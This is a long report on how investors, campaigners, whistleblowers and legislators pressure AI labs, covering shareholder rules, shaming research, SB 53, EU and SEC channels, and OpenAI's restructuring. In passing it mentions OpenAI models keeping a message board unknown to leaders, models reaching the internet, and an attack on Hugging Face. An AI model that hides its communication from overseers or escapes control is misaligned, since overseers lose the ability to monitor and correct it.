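More aggressive investors, who often campaign publicly, seem to succeed more often. An early draft of the study (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) cites research in which activist pension funds and hedge funds succeeded in 41 to 60 percent of cases. But hedge funds buy large stakes in medium-sized companies and often want changes that will raise the share price quickly, such as a sale of the business, while the asset manager in the study owned about 0.1 percent of the average company it contacted. The draft also cites a 2009 study by Marco Becht and colleagues, in which the median investment lasted 469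 days when investor and company cooperated and 1,284 days when they fought. Investors probably pick fights with companies that have already refused, so those figures don't prove that confrontation causes delay.

Private engagement also benefited from publicity. In 46.6 percent of the engagements, the company had been in the news the week before, although only some of that news concerned the same issue. In one case the manager approached a well-known technology company after Greenpeace publicly demanded that it become greener, and contacted it three times before recording a recycling plan as a success. The company was probably Apple, since Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Less confrontational’ investor engagement* (2015) names Apple's environmental initiatives among the successes. It also mentions Yahoo, which made new commitments on human rights and online freedom after media attention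 to its conduct in China. Nobody can separate the effect of the private letters in these cases from that of the public campaign.

The 18 percent figure is rough because the manager assessed its own results and the data end in mid-2009, when some requests were still under discussion. The study also can't show which companies would have made the change anyway, and the researchers warned that a less skilled and less well-funded investor would probably not match the manager's financial returns.

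Companies were more likely to agree to a request if they were large, cared about their reputation, and had agreed to one before. According to the 2012 draft, companies with plenty of cash and relatively low spending on research and investment were also more likely to agree. AI labs have the cash, but they spend enormous amounts on both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

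The changes that investors won also tended to be good for business. Shares in companies that agreed to them returned about 7 percent more over the following year than those of similar-sized companies, while refusals had no visible effect on the share price. An AI lab might likewise benefit financially from publishing a whistleblowing policy, but almost certainly not from postponing a flagship model.

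#### What Anthropic's shareholders can ask

The investor evidence became more relevant on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The first trades briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and Meta and Google's parent company have had public shareholders for years. Of the five best-known labs, only OpenAI still had no publicly traded shares.

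Any shareholder can write to a company privately. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, a qualifying shareholder can also make the company include a proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. The shareholder must have owned $25,000 of stock for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. An investor who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing could not submit a proposal before November 2027.

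Most shareholder proposals are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. Critics of AI have used them to ask companies for reports. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed but won more than a third of the votes.

This route may soon close. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that shareholders with no other right to a place in the company's papers would generally have to prepare and distribute their own, which would be expensive at a company with millions of investors. The SEC's staff had already stopped answering companies that asked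 whether they could leave a proposal out, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has argued that this withdrawal led to more productive engagement between companies and shareholders (Liekefett, Zaba and Goodwin, 2026). But the SEC also acknowledged that the rule gives shareholders more leverage in negotiations. An investor who can threaten a public vote has a better chance of getting a serious private meeting, so abolishing the rule would probably weaken private pressure as well.

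Even under the present rule, Anthropic's outside shareholders can't win a vote against its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, gives a company run by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, confirms that this includes shareholder proposals. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that holders of ordinary stock have the other 49.9 percent, and the founders own some of that stock too. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The founders of Meta and Google also hold most of the votes at their companies.

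This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to hurry as well as from those who want it to slow down. After the listing, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its models were safe. But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic is telling investors that it won't slow down on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

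Shareholders may still have some influence. The asset manager in Dimson's study had almost no votes, and the size of its holding made no clear difference to its success. If most outside shareholders backed a request, such as one for a yearly report on unresolved disagreements with evaluators, the founders would have to reject it in public. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock sue to enforce that duty, though courts usually defer to directors on how to balance the two.

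### Governments that campaigners shame

Founders who control most of the votes resemble an authoritarian government in that outsiders can embarrass them but can't remove them. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), which covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, was the first global statistical test of whether public criticism improves a government's treatment of its people. Hafner-Burton counted criticism from Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. She then compared it with each government's conduct the following year, controlling for past abuses, wealth, population, wars and democracy.

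Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections. They seldom stopped killing, torturing or imprisoning opponents, and some did it more. Hafner-Burton offered two explanations. A leader can pass an election law fairly easily but may not control every police officer or militia. Some leaders also use terror to offset the reforms that foreign critics have won, for example by beating up the opposition before an election.

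Her evidence for the improvement is weaker than the summary suggests. In her basic model, the gain in political rights a year after the criticism was not statistically significant. It was close to significant when she adjusted for how campaigners choose their targets, and just significant when she measured conduct three years later instead of one. The overall rise in terror was not significant after the adjustment for targets, and she urged particular caution about that result. Campaigners also tend to speak up when a government is getting worse, which makes their criticism look more harmful than it is.

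A lab could make a similar trade. If critics demand a system card, managers might take people off testing to write it, and the lab would look more open while knowing less about its model. Nobody has shown that a lab has done this. Lab executives also control their staff far better than most governments control their militias, although OpenAI's leaders did not know about their models' message board until it was too late. Critics who ask for a document should also ask how many people worked on the tests and for how long.

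#### When publicity works on a determined target

Later researchers studied individual prisoners, whose release is easier to date than an improvement in a country's general conduct. *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021) analysed cases in China from 1994 to 2017. Publicity from *The New York Times*, Amnesty International or the US State Department made prisoners about 70 percent more likely to be freed early, but only if it came before a court had sentenced them. Publicity after the sentence had no effect, and in recent years it may have reduced the chance of early release. Gruffydd-Jones linked the government's resistance mainly to its wish to look strong to foreigners. The prisoners who attracted publicity may have differed from the rest in ways that the data don't record.

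Labs don't jail anyone, but they also find it harder to reverse a decision after announcing it, so public critics should object to a launch before the lab announces a date. But contracts bar most people who know a lab's plans that early from discussing them.

In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein studied a 2015 American campaign to free 20 female political prisoners. They compared these women with others the State Department had considered for the campaign, and with other women imprisoned at the same time in the same countries. The women in the campaign were much more likely to be freed. The sample is small, and officials may have picked cases they expected to win, although comparing them with the other women the State Department considered reduces that problem.

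Interviews with American officials and an analysis of press coverage found little evidence that the campaign had worked by shaming foreign governments. The campaign's main effect was in Washington, where diplomats who wanted to press for the women's release had been stuck in arguments with colleagues who had other priorities. Public attention settled the argument in their favor, and they could then bargain privately and offer specific inducements. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, a summary of a talk by Weinstein, describes governments as most responsive when public pressure came with coercive private diplomacy.

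If the same thing happens with AI, public criticism of a lab may matter most to organisations that have power over the lab but haven't agreed to use it, such as a government department that buys its models, a large business customer, or a regulator with other priorities. An official who wants to press OpenAI over its monitoring will find it easier to persuade her own department after a week of bad headlines.

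### Campaigns for hens

Animal-welfare groups routinely combine private and public pressure. A group such as The Humane League writes to a restaurant chain or supermarket, asks it to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, and offers to discuss suppliers and costs. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the group starts a public campaign of protests, advertisements and messages to executives, and ends it when the company publishes a pledge. The group then tracks whether the company keeps its pledge.

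Hundreds of companies have signed pledges to use cage-free eggs. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, reported in 2023 that companies had met 89 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. McDonald's promised in 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years, and reached that goal by early 2024. By then, about 40 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from less than 10 percent a decade earlier.

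The campaigners compiled these numbers themselves, partly from companies' own reports, and many of the largest American pledges were not due until 2025 or later. Kroger, a supermarket chain, replaced its 2025 target with a lower one for 2030. California and several other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to change anyway. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to receive either private letters alone or letters followed by protests, so the share of pledges due to the protests is unknown.

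The cost of a change seems to matter a great deal to whether companies follow through. Progress has been much slower on a similar pledge for chickens raised for meat, which requires slower-growing breeds and more space and therefore costs more. Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards would have cost far more to keep than either pledge, and the company dropped it.

Hen welfare campaigners also have advantages that critics of labs lack. They can choose among hundreds of companies, start with one that is easily embarrassed, and use its pledge to persuade the next. Shoppers can go to another supermarket, whereas businesses that build products on a lab's models may need months to switch. Supermarkets compete too, but a deadline ten years away lets them all convert at roughly the same pace. A lab that agreed to slow down alone would worry about falling behind in the next six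 months. Critics could copy the method more easily by asking all the labs at once for something that doesn't affect the race, such as a fixed date for publishing every safety report.

### Do radical critics help moderate ones?

In all of these fields some people negotiate while others protest. The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more confrontational wing changes how people respond to its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in the 1980s after studying the funding of black civil rights organisations in the United States between 1957 and 1970. Donations to moderate groups rose as other groups became more militant. White donors may have been looking for a more acceptable alternative, but the movement was also growing for many other reasons.

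Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside a more radical one, whose tactics or aims the researchers varied. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, although its description had not changed. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

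Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the British protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group that uses conventional methods. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. A United Nations climate summit also took place that month, which may have affected opinions of Friends of the Earth.

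In separate experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads, reduced support for the cause itself. Both results can be true if people dislike the protesters, become slightly less supportive of the cause, and still prefer its moderate representatives.

#### Public attacks and private talks with the same lab

Nobody has tested the radical flank effect on the executives of an AI lab. The experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people with nothing at stake, so they apply best to voters and perhaps to legislators. The July 2026 petition asked only for the ability to slow down, and a call to ban superintelligence may well have made it look moderate to Congress. An executive, however, is the target of the criticism and may know the people on both sides of the movement by name.

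Moderates in AI safety have a harder time benefiting from the contrast with radicals, because people in the field often share friends, funders and former employers, while participants in the experiments could easily tell the two groups apart. Nanda worried that executives would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers. Executives might also apply that label to colleagues who had never criticised the lab publicly. OpenAI's subpoenas show that a company can suspect separate critics of coordinating. LeCun's hostility to people worried about AI risk may be another example, if Critch was right about its cause.

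The events of 2026 fit Nanda's fear less well. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face attack after Redwood's chief scientist had posted 13 pointed questions about it. After a summer of harsh public criticism, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. The attack probably did more than the criticism to increase access, but the criticism evidently didn't prevent the increase. The organisations that gained access were known for technical work, and their public statements had mostly been specific, so their experience may be a poor guide to how labs would treat a more hostile group.

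In the United Nations' human rights reviews, governments comment on one another's records. Research has found that they accept recommendations from friendly states more often than the same recommendations from others, which gives negotiators another reason to keep good relations. A lab may likewise take a suggestion from METR that it would reject from PauseAI. PauseAI still has reason to protest, since its protests may be why the lab wants to be seen working with METR.

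Private and public critics probably help each other most when they ask for the same specific thing. If campaigners demand named outside testers and an evaluator privately asks for the same, the lab can satisfy both by agreeing to the evaluator's request. But if campaigners demand that the lab shut down, agreeing to that request won't relieve the public pressure.

In hen welfare campaigns, one coalition can promise to stop protesting once a company signs, but critics of AI labs have no such coalition. A lab that gives an evaluator everything she asks for may still face the same public criticism, so an executive who expects this has less reason to make the deal. Public critics can partly make up for this by acknowledging when a lab has met one of their demands, even if they immediately press for the next.

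## Which official channels lie between private and public?

Evaluators can only advise a lab, while campaigners need public attention to put pressure on it. Someone who wants to do more than advise, but without publicity, can take a concern to a body with power over the lab: its compliance office, its board, a regulator, a state attorney general or a legislator, none of which has to make the concern public.

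Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, so employees who use these channels need to know whether the law protects them. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, based on what it says and who receives it. A complaint that is protected when made to one official may be unprotected when made to another official or to a reporter.

### The labs' own reporting lines

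OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced that policy with a 13-page version that covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). They can report concerns to a manager, the compliance team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous messages and lets the compliance team reply without learning who wrote them.

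OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy. Someone who reports it should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, while an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm someone. The compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they may close the matter. They may also pass it to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises only to tell the reporter when it ends.

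The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring raised the kind of issue that OpenAI lists as a safety concern. Executives had already decided that speed mattered more, so a compliance review could have concluded that the right people had made the decision. An employee might get further by alleging an intentional breach of the company's safety rules, which counts as misconduct.

AIWI, the whistleblower support group, had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of the group's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the rewrite before receiving them. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the result, and no published statistics. It also doubted that staff could enforce the promise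 not to retaliate beyond what the law already requires.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and outside research partners may be able to use it. Anonymous reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concern him. An employee presumably couldn't have used this channel to object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because rewriting a policy doesn't breach it. Anthropic also lists a forum for general safety suggestions and an emergency alert system in its *Voluntary Commitments*.

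#### What staff think of these channels

AIWI's campaign asks labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then data on how well those policies work, including how many reports the labs receive, what happens to the reports, and how many of the people who made them later leave. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing. No major AI company did so when AIWI launched the campaign.

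AIWI also interviewed and surveyed current and former lab staff. Many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and another said managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal reporting. AIWI gives no totals, and people who distrust their employer were probably more willing to talk to AIWI.

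Their caution has some basis. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the stock market regulator, that about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company, as had 95 percent of the people in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator, but the real ratio could be much lower. Some gap is likely, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

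The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run, because the lawyers must act for the company. OpenAI has given its compliance team a larger role, but AIWI couldn't tell how independent that team is from the lawyers.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework can now be illegal.

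Any employee can therefore make a protected report that a lab has ignored its own framework, misled the public about catastrophic risks, or failed to tell the state about a serious incident. A smaller group of "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, can also report dangers even when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this group could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

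The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, arising from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
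- carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Read literally, this leaves out a risk of 49 deaths and a cyberattack of any size that a person directs the model to carry out. New York's general whistleblower law protects people who report a danger of significant harm to even one person. An OpenAI employee who went to the authorities in June 2026 because models were reaching the internet would have struggled to show a risk of 50 deaths. She would have had a better case if she could argue that OpenAI was breaking its published framework.

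Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate. The law does not explicitly protect her if she goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It does not protect contractors, who often test models for the labs, or outside evaluators. The METR staff who now work inside Anthropic would have to rely on their access agreement for protection.

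#### What happens after a report

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for middle managers to hide a complaint from them, though a quarterly summary would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

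AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or the yearly notice of rights that SB 53 allows as one way of informing staff. OpenAI may still do these things. The policy appears more generous in letting all staff use the anonymous line.

The Institute for Law & AI identified two weaknesses in the law's protection of employees. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but to be protected from retaliation she must have reasonable cause for her belief. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her.

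If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, so a lab has more to fear from her lawsuit than from the fine. The fine for breaking the law's publishing and reporting rules can reach $1 million.

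The attorney general can act when a lab has broken the law, but has no clear mandate to intervene if a lab's dangerous conduct is legal. State attorneys general have other powers over labs, such as supervising charities, which is why critics of OpenAI's restructuring wrote to them.

### The EU's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched its own channel for reporting suspected breaches of the act in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer officials' questions and follow the progress of their report. The deadline for feedback is three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's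 *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Others can use a separate complaints form but must give their names, as the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains.

People who used the whistleblower tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality for a little over eight months, until the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive began to cover reports of AI Act breaches on 2 August 2026. The directive gives people who make these reports legal protection from retaliation. It covers many more people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, so an outside evaluator has a better chance of protection in Europe than in California. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive works through each member state's legislation, so it is likely to help a lab's staff in Dublin more than their colleagues in San Francisco.

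The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, unlike SB 53. OpenAI sets out the conditions in an appendix for its European staff. Publication may be protected if:

- the person has already reported the problem internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in the time the law allows
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest
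- she reasonably believes that going to the authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence

She has to judge whether these conditions are met before she knows whether a court will agree. An official may not have finished reviewing her report, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether an unreleased model is an imminent danger. OpenAI otherwise treats unauthorised media leaks as misconduct.

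### Congress and the proposed federal law

No US federal statute deals specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

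The federal AI whistleblower bill, S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could be reinstated with double back pay (Legisletter, *S. 1792*, 2026). Legisletter does not list the press as a recipient, so a leak to a newspaper would probably remain unprotected.

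The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and stayed there, even after 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, so it may do at least as well in the new Democratic Senate.

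*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Congress should offer broader protection than its current proposals would. The paper cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Her concerns would be unlikely to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so in California she would probably have needed to report a breach of some law to be protected.

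The labs have not consistently supported such laws. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against legislation containing whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a House package would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models with federal rules. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive, so staff could lose them before Grassley's bill offered a replacement.

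#### Going to a legislator's office

An employee can tell a member of Congress what she knows, but her legal protection is uncertain. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. OpenAI promises staff that they may report to Congress in good faith without telling the company first.

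A single legislator usually needs the support of a committee's leaders to compel a lab to answer questions, and Democrats will control the committees from January. Lau and colleagues have been tracking which investigations incoming committee chairs have promised, including investigations into AI companies. Lab staff who know which documents exist could help those chairs a lot, because a subpoena is much more effective when it names a particular email. A legislator can also read out information from staff at a hearing, so anyone who wants it kept confidential should agree terms with the office before handing it over.

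### The securities regulator

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which, according to Transformer, appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such reports. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations, and the complaint relied on this kind of protection. The whistleblowers therefore had to show only that OpenAI's contracts were unlawful, not that its models were dangerous.

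OpenAI published its reporting policy about three months later, but press coverage had already embarrassed the company, so the complaint's effect is unclear. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action.

#### What a stock-market listing adds

A listed company must regularly disclose information to investors, and a materially false statement about safety can amount to securities fraud. Suppose Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, told investors that it had completed a safety test it had actually skipped. An employee could report the false statement to the SEC even if no AI law required the test. If the company had told investors that its models were dangerous, she would have nothing to report under securities law, however worried she was.

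Listing also gives staff more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers double back pay if they face retaliation, and the SEC can pay them a share of large penalties. But AIWI warns that, under the Supreme Court's Digital Realty ruling, Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company. An employee at OpenAI, which isn't yet listed, might therefore lack protection under either act if she took a securities concern only to the compliance team.

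Neither act does much to protect someone who talks to a newspaper. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after giving information to a reporter, holding that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect leaks to the press.

### What the reporter and the public find out

| Route | Does the person who reported learn the outcome? | Can outsiders tell that anyone reported? | Does the law protect going to the press instead? |
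|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's line for safety concerns | She learns that the review has ended | No | Only in the EU, under conditions |
| SB 53's internal channel | Yes, through monthly updates | No | No |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 gives her no right to know | Only from yearly totals, starting in 2027 | No |
| EU AI Office | She should get feedback within three to six months | No published figures | Under conditions |
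| Proposed federal law | Depends on who receives the report | Depends on who receives the report | Apparently not |
| SEC | Often not, unless a case leads to an award | Only if the SEC acts publicly or someone talks | No |
| Legislator's office | Depends on the office | Only if the legislator raises it publicly | No |

SB 53's internal channel is the best of these for the person who reports, at least on paper, because monthly updates would show her whether the company is doing anything. But she may not be free to share them. The EU tool is better for someone who doesn't trust the lab, because officials receive the report and must still reply to her.

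The public learns very little from any of these channels. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't request them. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized, aggregate summary each year of the reports the office has reviewed. Even that will be hard to interpret, because a total of three reports could mean that the labs are careful, that their staff are afraid, or that few employees know the hotline exists.

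The few known uses of these channels include the SEC complaint and Shane Jones's letters to officials about Microsoft's image generator. During a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave METR some informal information on how much staff used its internal channel. AIWI collected cases from AI and the wider technology industry and found that most people had first raised their concerns internally and usually went outside only after that failed. Such a collection leaves out people whose managers fixed the problem.

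Labs could fill much of this gap without naming anyone. Each year they could publish how many safety concerns staff raised through the official line, how many reached the board, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there. Smaller labs might have to combine several years so that colleagues couldn't guess who had complained.

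## Where should public criticism be made?

Official channels make so little information public that a critic who wants public pressure on a lab has to go public herself. She can post on a forum or social media, talk to a reporter, sign an open letter, file something in court or testify to a legislature. Her choice of venue affects who reads the criticism, how carefully anyone checks it, and what happens to her if she gets something wrong.

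### Five venues compared

| Venue | Who reads it | Who checks it | Speed | How the lab can answer | The critic's legal position | What it is bad at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum or social media post | Researchers and lab staff, occasionally millions of others | Readers, after it appears | Minutes | Reply underneath, or ignore it | She can be sued for false statements of fact | Reliably reaching officials |
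| Press report | The public, officials, investors | Reporters, editors and lawyers, before it appears | Days to months | Comment in the story | The publisher shares the risk, but the law seldom protects a source | Technical detail |
| Open letter | The people it addresses, and reporters | The signatories, before they sign | Weeks | Publish a reply, or agree with the vaguer parts | Much as for a post, with more protection if it asks officials to act | Revealing new facts |
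| Court filing | The judge, lawyers, reporters | The other side's lawyers and the judge | Months to years | File a defence, sue back, demand documents | Strong protection from defamation claims, but high costs | Anything outside the legal claim |
| Testimony | Legislators, their staff, reporters | Legislators, by asking questions | Weeks or months, and usually by invitation | Send its own witness | Strong protection from defamation claims, but lying is usually a crime | Making anyone act |

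Posts reach specialists quickly because so many specialists use the same sites. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that most of the interesting conversations happened on Twitter, where lab employees were "pretty open about what they think" (transcript on openparliament.ca). But nobody can predict how widely a post will spread. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views by 13 September 2026, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, got for his 2024 thread explaining his resignation from OpenAI.

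A reporter can keep a source's name out of the story, as Vox did when it published OpenAI's exit papers. But the reporter also decides what the story is about, and may give one sentence to a point that took the source a year to understand. The signatories of an open letter control its wording, but they all have to accept every sentence, so the boldest claims tend to disappear. "Pacing the Frontier", for example, asked for very little.

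The legal differences matter most to a critic whose claims a lab disputes. In the United States, a company that sues for defamation generally has to prove that the critic stated something false as fact, and a well-known company often also has to prove that she knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England the company must first show serious financial loss, but the critic then has to prove that the statement was true. Critics usually can't be sued for defamation over relevant statements they make in court papers or to a legislature. In California this protection can extend to a letter asking officials to investigate. A former employee who is protected from a defamation suit may still have broken a confidentiality agreement, so she should ask a lawyer which facts she may include.

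### OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control

The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring went through nearly every venue in the table. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run itself, and that the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

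Two elected attorneys general could obstruct the plan through their power over charities: Kathleen Jennings in Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it held its assets. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, was already suing the company for abandoning its original purpose. OpenAI countersued in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

#### The former employees' brief

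On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. The law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them. They argued that the nonprofit agreeing to give up its controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They also described meetings, memos and company leaders' promises to staff.

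One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, because he held much of his life savings in OpenAI equity. That made it harder for OpenAI to dismiss him as financially motivated.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide. People discussing the ruling online pointed out that if Musk's lawyers had wanted these facts in the case, they could have asked the employees for evidence directly. The twelve employees had the first-hand knowledge a witness needs, but an amicus brief is a poor way to introduce it because neither side can question its authors.

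The brief still reached the public, where it had more effect than in court. Bloomberg Law and Fortune reported on it the day Lessig filed it, weeks before the judge turned it down, and other outlets followed.

#### The letter to the attorneys general

Six days after the brief, a different group wrote to Bonta and Jennings. Fortune reported that more than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and that the group also sent it to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) is mostly legal argument. It quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation and lists six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt. The signatories asked the two officials to demand answers from OpenAI and stop the restructuring.

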